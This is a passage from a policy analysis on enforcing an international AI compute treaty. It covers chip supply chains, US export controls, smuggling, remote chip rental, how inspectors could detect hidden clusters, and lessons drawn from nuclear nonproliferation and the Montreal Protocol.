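| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Memory for a rival's chips | Shipments to each chipmaker |
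| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025 | Sales of finished chips | Who buys them |
| Data centres | The United States had almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters in May 2025 | Electricity and rented computing power | What the chips are doing |

No single government controls the whole supply chain. To restrict supply, Washington needs the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to cooperate, or has to claim authority over foreign products made with American technology. It does not always get the cooperation it wants. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that some American lawmakers want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

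Memory and packaging are the easiest stages at which to target AI without harming other industries, because AI chips use most of the supply. AI chips use a much smaller share of advanced logic production, which also serves products such as phones. Memory is also the largest component cost of an AI chip, and Epoch AI estimates that its share of that cost rose from 52% to 63%. The United States added some high-bandwidth memory to its export controls in December 2024.

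Memory supply is not spreading to new countries. Nvidia certified three suppliers of the latest type of memory in June 2026, but early estimates in TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* put SK Hynix's share of the supply for Nvidia's newest chips at 60–70% and Samsung's at 20–30%.

Fabs and packaging firms already carry out some of the checks a treaty would need. Since January 2025, American rules have set out how they should investigate their customers. Under the November 2026 update, described in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a fab or packager anywhere in the world also needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless an approved or authorised company designed them. Inspectors enforcing a treaty could use the records from these checks to count new chips.

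### China's own machines and chips

China cannot buy EUV machines, so it is trying to build substitutes for foreign equipment, starting with immersion DUV machines. These can make 7-nanometre-class chips if a fab exposes the silicon several times, though the extra steps cause more errors. Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a state-owned company in Shanghai has begun production and plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes 130 a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

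In June 2026, a month before this news, the AI Futures Project predicted that China would not make these machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. Five machines are not a commercial scale, so the July news does not contradict that forecast, although *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treats it as counting against it. According to Soha, no chipmaker has confirmed using one in production, and a fab normally needs at least two years to test and approve a completely new machine. The bank UBS expects mass production sooner than the AI Futures Project does, in two to five years.

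EUV is much further off. China completed a prototype in early 2025 that produced EUV light but had not made a chip. A startup, Langdao Silex, showed a separate light source in autumn 2026. It delivers a little over 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). The company hopes to sell it within three to five years. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One suspects that the announcement is partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

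Chinese AI chips are still scarce. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Quality has also been a problem. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). DeepSeek and Z.ai have since worked with Huawei on better systems. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether those systems can sustain long training runs.

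Chinese production has therefore done little so far to weaken American power to slow China down, but it matters more for a treaty. At 4% of Nvidia's output, China would make 40,000 H100s' worth of computing power for every million that Nvidia makes. Records from TSMC's fabs would not include these chips, so inspectors would have to visit Chinese fabs to count them.

### Chips that cross the border

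Smuggling has already weakened the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI says this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, enough to buy roughly 96,000 H100s at 2025 prices. Customs records can differ for innocent reasons, so the gap is not proof, but Epoch's separate estimate of smuggling starts at 290,000 chips or their equivalent. Investigators have also found some of Nvidia's newer chips, which China cannot legally import, in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

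Washington has also chosen to allow some chip sales to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell certain chips there. Licensed sales help China catch up just as smuggled chips do, but they are less of a problem for a future treaty because the seller's record of the buyer would give inspectors a place to start looking for the chips.

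### Chips that stay abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import chips can rent them in another country. The 2023 rules blocked exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not clearly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold their computing power. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

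Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required suppliers of advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a company based in China, or in certain other countries, with more computing power than about 750 H100s. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too.

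Some effects came quickly. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries on the list, and Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Business Times. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe instead, where the rule also applies.

The delays at Chinese developers are weaker evidence that the rule works. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was already running late when the rule arrived, partly because of better defences against distillation. Moonshot fears a year's wait between major releases, but only if it loses all its overseas capacity. Existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so the full effect would not show by early December. Chan told VOA that limits on distillation hurt sooner, because developers use other models' answers to refine a model they have already built. Limits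 on rental mostly affect the large initial training run for the next flagship.

The rule also faces legal doubts. The bureau used to advise that selling computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware or software. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had also asked Congress for a law to regulate remote access. A court might decide that the bureau needed that law before issuing the rule.

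Rental has also put large stocks of chips in smaller states. A guest on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* said in January 2025 that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Gulf states are offering energy and money to attract more.

Despite this growth, the chips are still subject to outside influence because these countries want new ones. Washington has threatened to penalise countries that tolerate evasion of its rules, and Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But a supplier can only withhold future chips. A country content with its existing chips could keep running them after losing access to new ones, and inspecting them under a treaty would require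 its permission.

### Slowing a rival and enforcing a treaty

Export controls can succeed even if many chips get through. If the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, smuggling may reduce the US advantage without ending it. But a treaty that strictly limits training can fail because of one hidden cluster.

The 750-chip rental limit shows how different the two jobs are. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, around 40% of its peak, 750 of them would take nearly eleven years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest American training runs of 2025 used more than that, so a Chinese company that stayed under the limit could not keep up with the frontier by renting chips.

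The same 750 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the training limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, in 39 days. One legal rental contract would therefore provide enough compute to break the treaty. The chips could match the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 in about five months. The American rule may be effective at slowing Chinese developers but useless for enforcing a strict treaty.

But enforcement would be greatly helped by China joining a treaty. American officials now have to trace chips through shell companies and foreign customs records without Beijing's help. A treaty could require China to declare its data centres, open its fabs to inspectors and prosecute smugglers. Inspectors would still need to catch the government if it lied, but they would not face opposition from the whole Chinese state from the start.

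### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a treaty into three tasks. Every group of chips large enough to break the agreement must be under some kind of control, so governments have to:

- prevent anyone from acquiring new chips outside the control system
- detect existing chips that are outside it
- prevent chips inside it from escaping control, for example by running forbidden training

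They then ask what happens to each task as dangerous training needs less compute.

Preventing uncontrolled acquisition of chips depends on the chokepoints. Governments would track each new chip from the fab through packaging to a monitored data centre, refuse transfers to anyone outside the system and shut any fab they could not track. This gets harder as a violation requires fewer chips. A smuggler who needs 10,000 chips has to divert an entire data centre's worth, while one who needs 100 can take a single shipment. Secret fabs would also become more practical if a violation required fewer or simpler chips. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to keep working, because inspectors would follow each chip separately and the supply chain is unlikely to spread out in the coming years.

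As the compute needed to break an agreement falls, more facilities could do so, and inspectors would have to watch all of them. This makes violations harder to prevent, though not necessarily impossible. Inspectors could watch the chips with cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, or repeat some of the declared work to verify it. If they still had doubts, they could have the power cut.

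Detecting hidden chips is the first task to fail. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each facility would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at the speed assumed above.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, unusual on a building of this size | 3 days |
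| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 9.5 months |

Satellites can find most facilities in the first row if nobody is hiding them. Electricity records help less, because crypto mines and some factories also draw large, steady amounts of power. Below 10,000 chips, a data centre quickly becomes hard to tell from other buildings. The draft treaty would require monitoring of anything above 16 H100s, a threshold over 600 times lower than what satellites can reliably find. Its inspectors would have to depend on declarations, sales records, informants and intelligence agencies.

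As training costs fall, dangerous projects move down the table. If efficiency triples every year, a project in the first row would reach the last in a little over four years.

The figure of 10,000 rests on a single study of satellite images. Its classifier found every data centre in the sample above ten megawatts and missed the four smaller ones, but four is too few to set a precise detection limit. Intelligence agencies may do better, and a government could make detection harder by trying to hide a facility. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult but possible to hide as many as 100,000 chips.

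Using sales records, Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located facilities holding only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten believe further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

If governments tracked every new chip from a certain date, they would only have to search for those sold earlier. Barnett considers tracking new chips much easier than finding old ones. Each year of untracked sales adds to the number that inspectors must find later, which makes a treaty harder to enforce even if the same few companies still make all the chips.

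### Training across scattered sites

A developer could also try to divide a forbidden training run among many small clusters. One cluster of 16 H100s would take almost five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Five could do it in a year if dividing the work didn't slow them down, and each would be small enough to escape the draft treaty's monitoring.

Splitting training across several sites makes it less efficient, because the chips constantly exchange results and connections between sites are much slower than those inside one building. Newer methods reduce the amount of data that sites have to exchange. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* says a Chinese network linking computers in 40 cities reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre, but Introl is a vendor repeating the claim without independent tests. A fibre network between official data centres is also not much like a secret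 project using ordinary connections. Scattered training may become a way around a treaty, but it has not yet been proven to work as one.

Under the November rule, the bureau adds together the capacity of digitally linked sites that share their work, so a Chinese customer can't avoid the limit by dividing one job among several data centres (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). This works only for known sites. For hidden ones, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, though he admits that a skilled adversary might disguise the traffic.

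### Do the controls speed up their own replacement?

China wanted its own chip industry before the United States tried to stop it. The "Made in China 2025" plan dates from 2015, four years before Washington first restricted sales to Huawei. The controls have given China more reason to want one. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* argues that Beijing will accept slower chips and higher power use in return for a supply that nobody can cut off. After the November rule, for example, Moonshot planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

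Export controls encourage China to build a replacement for Nvidia's chips, but they also deny it the machines and memory it needs to do so quickly. In August 2025, the Hindustan Times opinion article *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy* claimed that Huawei's chips were quickly filling the gap and that Z.ai's success proved the controls counterproductive, but it also said that Z.ai's model ran on Nvidia chips. More than a year later, Epoch still expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia.

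The controls could therefore be useful for several years but reduce Washington's influence later. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind in the near term, while Chinese developers become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Under a treaty signed soon, the United States and its allies could threaten to cut off China's chip supply if it cheated. If China built its own advanced supply chain first, that threat would no longer work, and inspectors in Taiwan could no longer count most of the world's AI chips.

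A treaty could still work if China built an independent chip industry. The United States and its allies would control one supply chain and China the other, so together they could deny chips to almost everyone else. But China would have to agree to restrict its own sales and let inspectors into its fabs. After years of American controls designed to hold China back, Beijing might suspect that any plan to track chips had the same purpose.

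## Did the spread of nuclear technology prevent agreement?

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of governments trying to control a dangerous technology while more countries learned to make it. If agreement were always easier with fewer capable states, it would have been easiest in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The table lists some of the main agreements and failures, with the number of nuclear-armed states at the time.

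| Year | Outcome | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | The Baruch Plan for international control fails | 1: the United States |
| 1963 | The Partial Test Ban Treaty restricts testing | 4: adding the Soviet Union, Britain and France |
| 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opens for signature | 6: adding China and, in secret, Israel |
| 1995 | NPT members extend the treaty indefinitely | 8: adding India and Pakistan, neither with a declared arsenal |
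| 2026 | New START, which limited American and Russian arsenals, expires | 9: adding North Korea |

### Why the American monopoly produced no deal

In 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international agency to control and inspect nuclear work in every country, with no government able to veto the punishment of a violator. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, each beginning only after the matching stage of control was in place. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first and to keep its veto. That December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But Moscow could still block the plan in the Security Council, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch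 Plan*.

The United States was the only country with the bomb, but a deal also needed the Soviet Union, which was already trying to build its own. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have given up that effort and admitted inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. If the arrangement had collapsed partway through, only the Americans would have known how to make more. Andrei Gromyko, who represented Moscow in the talks, later wrote that Stalin would not have given up his bomb project and understood that Truman would not give up his weapons. *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, by Carl Robichaud in Asterisk, quotes this judgement. It also notes that a 1949 American intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and that the Soviet Union tested one within months of the report.

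### Later agreements asked for less

The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Negotiators had hoped to ban underground tests too. In *The President's News Conference* (March 1963), Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had accepted the principle of inspection and that the two sides were arguing over whether to have seven inspections or three. Leaving out underground tests removed this dispute, since countries could detect the other kinds from outside the testing country.

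In a message to the Senate, excerpted in Time's *To Govern Is to Choose*, Kennedy called the treaty "the first concrete result of 18 years of effort" to limit the arms race, but said it would inhibit the race rather than prohibit it. By 12 September, he could report that more than 90 governments had signed. France and China, which had the most testing still to do, refused to sign.

The NPT made few demands on countries that already had the bomb. Those that had tested one before 1967 promised not to help others get one, and all other members promised never to acquire one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect the civilian nuclear programmes of members without weapons. In return, these members would get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament "in good faith", though with no timetable. France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India,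 Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out at first. But membership grew to 91 countries by 1975, and 187 could attend the review in 2000, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Grand Nuclear Bargain* (2000).

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members made it permanent. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, find that the end of the Cold War strengthened efforts against proliferation, because countries that resisted the treaty could no longer use the rivalry between the two superpowers to escape pressure. Many people had expected the end of the Cold War to weaken those efforts.

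Agreement was not always easier when fewer states had nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan, the most ambitious proposal, failed when one state had the bomb, and governments made the NPT permanent when eight did. But this history doesn't show that spread makes agreement easier. The successful treaties demanded much less than the Baruch Plan, and governments signed the first of them after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers.

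Nuclear weapons also remained concentrated in two countries even as more states acquired them. The United States and Russia still held 90% of the world's 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). As with frontier AI, the number of developers grew faster than the number of governments whose consent was most necessary for a deal.

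### The nuclear powers that never appeared

Kennedy said in the same March news conference that he was "haunted" by the thought of ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four. He feared that a president in the 1970s might face "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with nuclear weapons, but nine nations have them today.

Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had done so by then, India and South Africa did so later, and the other four never did. McNamara expected many countries beyond these eight to acquire the bomb eventually, because the cost of nuclear weapons might fall by a factor of two to five. His reasoning resembles the argument that cheaper training will multiply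 the number of AI developers.

Kennedy forecast that nuclear weapons would spread if diplomacy failed, so the outcome doesn't prove his fear was foolish. He used the forecast to argue for a test ban, and the United States and the Soviet Union later worked together on the NPT. Fear of spread helped produce both agreements.

Most of the countries that considered nuclear weapons but never acquired them stopped before launching a programme. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. (Another summary of the same paper gives 16 launches.) One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. Using the count of 17, 14 countries explored a programme without launching one, while more than half of those that launched one acquired weapons. A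 treaty that takes effect only after a country has launched a programme may therefore come too late.

### Centrifuges within reach

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that most states have been able to make nuclear weapons for decades. If he is right, technical difficulty alone does not explain the low number.

A uranium bomb needs uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. A gas centrifuge separates this isotope by spinning uranium in gas form so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Each centrifuge separates very little, so a plant passes the gas through many in turn. Kemp finds that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or any material that export controls could block. Secret centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect.

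Kemp studied the history of about twenty national centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he concluded that 14 countries had succeeded with very modest technical and human resources. The centrifuge design had stayed the same while ordinary engineering improved. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Some countries could still fail because they managed research badly, as Libya did and Iraq may have.

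The countries in Kemp's study all chose to try to develop centrifuges, and some that never tried might have found it harder. Export controls can also delay a programme or make it more expensive without stopping it. Still, his evidence makes it very unlikely that denying countries the technology explains most of the nuclear restraint since the 1980s. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but never built a bomb.

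Researchers disagree about whether help with civilian nuclear technology makes weapons more likely. *Spreading Temptation* draws on more than 2,000 cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and finds that even training scientists or supplying research reactors raises the chance that a country will seek and get the bomb. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that an energy programme makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Both effects could be real, since technical help makes a bomb easier to build but dependence on foreign suppliers increases the penalty for building one.

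### Why did most countries stop?

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine two older accounts of the NPT. In one, it is a grand bargain that most countries keep willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers. In the other, it is a cartel through which the superpowers stop anyone else from joining them. They use a mathematical model to argue that neither willing compliance nor coercion is enough alone. Some countries want the bomb whatever others do, so the superpowers have to coerce them, but they can manage this only if most countries comply willingly.

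Suppose the superpowers can coerce only five countries, and 25 want the bomb. Most of the 25 can then ignore the threat of coercion. But if 20 of them would forgo the bomb as long as their rivals did too, the superpowers can concentrate on the remaining five, and success there reassures the other 20. The superpowers also have to cooperate with each other, because otherwise one could leave enforcement to the other, or gain an ally by letting a country build the bomb.

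Coe and Vaynman attribute this cooperation to the trouble that newly nuclear allies caused the superpowers, as France became more independent of Washington and China of Moscow. They support the theory with records of the NPT negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the treaty or broke its rules. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes their account of the motive. He thinks the Soviet Union cared mainly about keeping West Germany from getting the bomb, and that the United States changed course once Soviet missiles could reach it. Either motive could have led the two rivals to cooperate against newcomers, so his objection weakens the rest of the theory less than it weakens their account of the motive.

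American and Soviet protection also gave allies less reason to want a bomb. The United States promised to defend allies that gave up nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions in Eastern Europe. It's hard to say how much the promises themselves achieved. Hal Brands, another reviewer in the forum, asks whether West Germany and South Korea relied on the American guarantee or on the American troops stationed there. The United States also relaxed its pressure over nuclear programmes when it needed a country's help. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of American objections to Pakistan's programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

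The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions may have prevented more nuclear weapons programmes than their visible record suggests. Governments that fear sanctions may never start a programme, so the ones that get sanctioned tend to be those that care least about punishment. Asterisk likewise finds that sanctions have a mixed record in the hardest cases but have deterred other countries.

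Other explanations focus on countries' own reasons for not building nuclear weapons. Kincade, in a paper for a US Air Force research institute, notes that the spread of nuclear weapons slowed even as knowledge of how to build them became more available. He thinks domestic political decisions mattered at least as much as suppliers' controls. Many governments also came to believe that a respectable country does not build the bomb. Regional treaties made this restraint easier. The Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), which all 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed, let neighbours reassure one another that none of them was seeking a bomb. The treaty became more valuable to each party as more countries joined.

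The evidence doesn't cleanly separate these explanations, because a government that feared sanctions and one that never wanted the bomb would both have started no programme. The timing fits political explanations better than technical ones, since most countries still held back after centrifuges came within their reach. The explanations also complement each other, because whenever protection or domestic politics kept a country from wanting a bomb, the superpowers had one fewer country to coerce.

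### The treaty after its 2026 review

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they need consensus to adopt a final document. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row that failed to reach consensus. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that three consecutive reviews had never failed before.

Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the United States insisted on criticising Iran in the document (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Iran refused to accept this and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. In 2022 Russia had objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and in 2015 the United States had blocked consensus in a dispute over the Middle East. Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with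 a whimper* that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time.

Under the consensus rule, a quarrel between two of the 191 parties can block agreement by all of them, which fits the worry that large numbers make agreement harder. But the United States or Russia was involved in each of these quarrels, so a smaller conference that included them might have failed too. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament. New START had only two parties, and it expired in February 2026 with no successor.

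The NPT remains in force without a new agreement because its members made it permanent in 1995. Iran poses more serious problems for the treaty than failed conferences do. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran had enriched uranium almost to weapons grade and that, by May 2026, it had not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. Inspectors therefore cannot check what happened to the material there.

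Some American allies are also less sure of American protection. *Navigating the New Nuclear Map* reports persistent public support in South Korea, Poland and elsewhere for acquiring nuclear weapons or hosting an ally's. *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (Khotcholava, November 2026) reports that the treaty's members are still divided over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses. If security guarantees and cooperation between the great powers explain much of the treaty's past success, weaker guarantees and worse relations between those powers threaten it more than the number of members does.

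### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI has no counterpart to enriched uranium or plutonium, scarce materials that a group of suppliers can deny to everyone else. They accept that chips come closest, but doubt that chip controls can last. Kemp's work weakens this contrast because, if he is right, far more countries can enrich uranium than can make an advanced AI chip, and the nuclear regime has lasted for decades without a secure technical barrier.

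A bigger difference is that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays much the same, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. The IAEA's task has therefore changed much more slowly than an AI inspectorate's would. A country that steals a centrifuge design also still has to build a plant, which it would not have to do with a copied AI model.

The number of AI developers is a weaker objection. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argued that AI is harder to control because tens of firms and countries are developing it. However, few of those firms are near the frontier.

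The difference between a nuclear test, which is a clear event, and an AI advance, which is not, also matters less than it seems. A country either has a bomb or doesn't, while Horowitz and Kahn point out that the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, so governments would certainly argue about when a model had become too dangerous. But a country's nuclear status can also be unclear. Israel armed itself without announcing it, and NPT members may legally enrich uranium until they are close to a weapon. An AI treaty could use a compute threshold as its dividing line, though it would be imperfect.

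Some ambiguity about a technology's purpose may even help. Reid Pauly argues in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Watson Institute, 2021) that a government caught with suspicious nuclear technology can back down more easily if it can claim its purpose was always peaceful. A government caught with an oversized AI cluster could make a similar claim and save face while shutting it down.

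Commercial value creates a much harder problem. Most countries lost little income by forgoing nuclear weapons, and the NPT could offer them reactors as compensation. With AI, the system that a treaty forbids may be the most profitable product on the market. Restricting only military use would not solve this problem, because a civilian model could also escape human control. An AI treaty could offer members access to safer models, but they would still be giving up a potentially very profitable product as well as a weapon.

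Governments also knew what nuclear weapons could do before they agreed to limit them. Robichaud traces the taboo against the bomb to the details that emerged from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has caused nothing comparable, so many governments may doubt that restraint is worth what they would give up.

The nuclear regime has also survived failures that a strict AI treaty might not. Nine of more than 190 countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared, and deterrence has so far discouraged those nine from using them against one another. If a single uncontrollable AI system could cause a global catastrophe, even one successful violator would be too many, and the threat of retaliation would not prevent an accident.

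The NPT also did much more to stop newcomers than to restrain the leaders. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union were still aiming 57,000 nuclear weapons at each other. The NPT is a useful precedent for an agreement in which the United States and China restrict everyone else, but a poor one for the draft AI treaty, which would require both of them to stop as well. The Baruch Plan would have required something closer to this from the two leading powers of its day, and they could not agree on who should give up what first.

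## Did ozone and chemical weapons treaties depend on few producers?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons entirely. Both went further than the NPT because they required the leading states to give up the same things as everyone else. If these treaties worked because there were few producers, the spread of AI makes an agreement to limit it less likely to succeed.

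### Who made the chemicals?

The main ozone-destroying chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foam and electronics. An industry survey, the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982), lists nineteen companies from nine countries that were still making the two most common CFCs. Five were American and four Japanese. The nineteen companies made about 84% of estimated world output, and two Indian companies made less than 0.2%. The rest came from the Soviet bloc, but the survey had to extrapolate from Soviet figures that ended in 1975 and assumed that China made none.

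Probably about nineteen states in the ozone treaty produced CFCs and related chemicals. UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991) lists declared production for 1986 from twelve countries and the European Economic Community (EEC). Four EEC members reported plants of their own, and a 1981 survey also lists plants in West Germany, Italy and Greece. The treaty's members made 99.5% of reported world output. Some producers never reported, but even if all the missing output came from outside the treaty, its members would still have made almost 98%.

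Use of the chemicals was more concentrated than these counts suggest.

| User | Share of world consumption, 1986 |
|---|---|
| United States | 28% |
| EEC | 27% |
| Japan | 11% |
| Soviet Union | 11% |
| Other countries that had joined by May 1991 | 16% |
| Countries that had not joined | 7% |

The largest CFC producer was the American company DuPont. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). It still supplied about a quarter of the world's CFCs in 1988, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

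CFC production was therefore spread over more companies and many more countries than frontier AI, where about ten companies in two countries are now within a year of the best models. CFC production was also spreading quickly. Among the companies in the industry survey, output of the two main CFCs grew by less than 2% between 1986 and 1987 in both the United States and the EEC, but by 36% elsewhere (McDonald, 1989, *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*).

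### What a small industry made easier

Most CFCs escaped when people used or threw away products containing them, and less than 2% escaped during production. No government could have monitored every refrigerator, so the negotiators limited what each country produced and consumed, and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A government could enforce these limits by supervising a few factories and its ports.

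This method also made many members' poor records matter less. By May 1991, only 23 of the 48 parties that owed data for 1989 had sent any. Some customs officers could not recognise the chemicals, and the Maldives said it lacked the expertise to report. But the countries with the worst records mostly used very little of the chemicals, so their mistakes could hardly affect the ozone layer.

Having few producers also meant that one company could change the politics. In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs, which destroyed the industry's united front, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). Its motives were partly commercial. American producers had lost around 20% of the world market because of a 1978 American ban on most CFC aerosols, while European companies kept selling CFCs for spray cans. CFCs had become barely profitable. DuPont expected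 substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but nobody would buy them while the cheaper CFCs were available. In an industry of hundreds of small producers, no single company could have expected to gain so much from substitutes.

After the treaty, thirteen CFC producers shared the work of testing whether substitutes were safe. Falkner notes that the industries using CFCs, from large electronics firms to small repair shops, were too varied to coordinate in this way.

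But the same concentrated industry had spent most of the previous decade fighting regulation. A few large companies can organise against a treaty as easily as for one. DuPont's view of its interests changed in 1986.

### Why 1987 and not 1977?

Chemists first warned in 1974 that CFCs might destroy ozone. There were few producers then too, so their number cannot explain why governments waited thirteen years to sign the Montreal Protocol. The table compares the other main influences and is based on Maxwell and Briscoe, Falkner, McDonald, and DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000).

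| | 1974–1984 | At signing in 1987 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm | A theory; by 1983, estimates of ozone loss had fallen to 2–4% | An ozone hole over Antarctica, with its cause in dispute | Expeditions and reviews implicate CFCs |
| Substitutes | DuPont finds candidates, then stops funding the research | Industry says it could develop them within five years | DuPont plans to sell a leading one from late 1990 |
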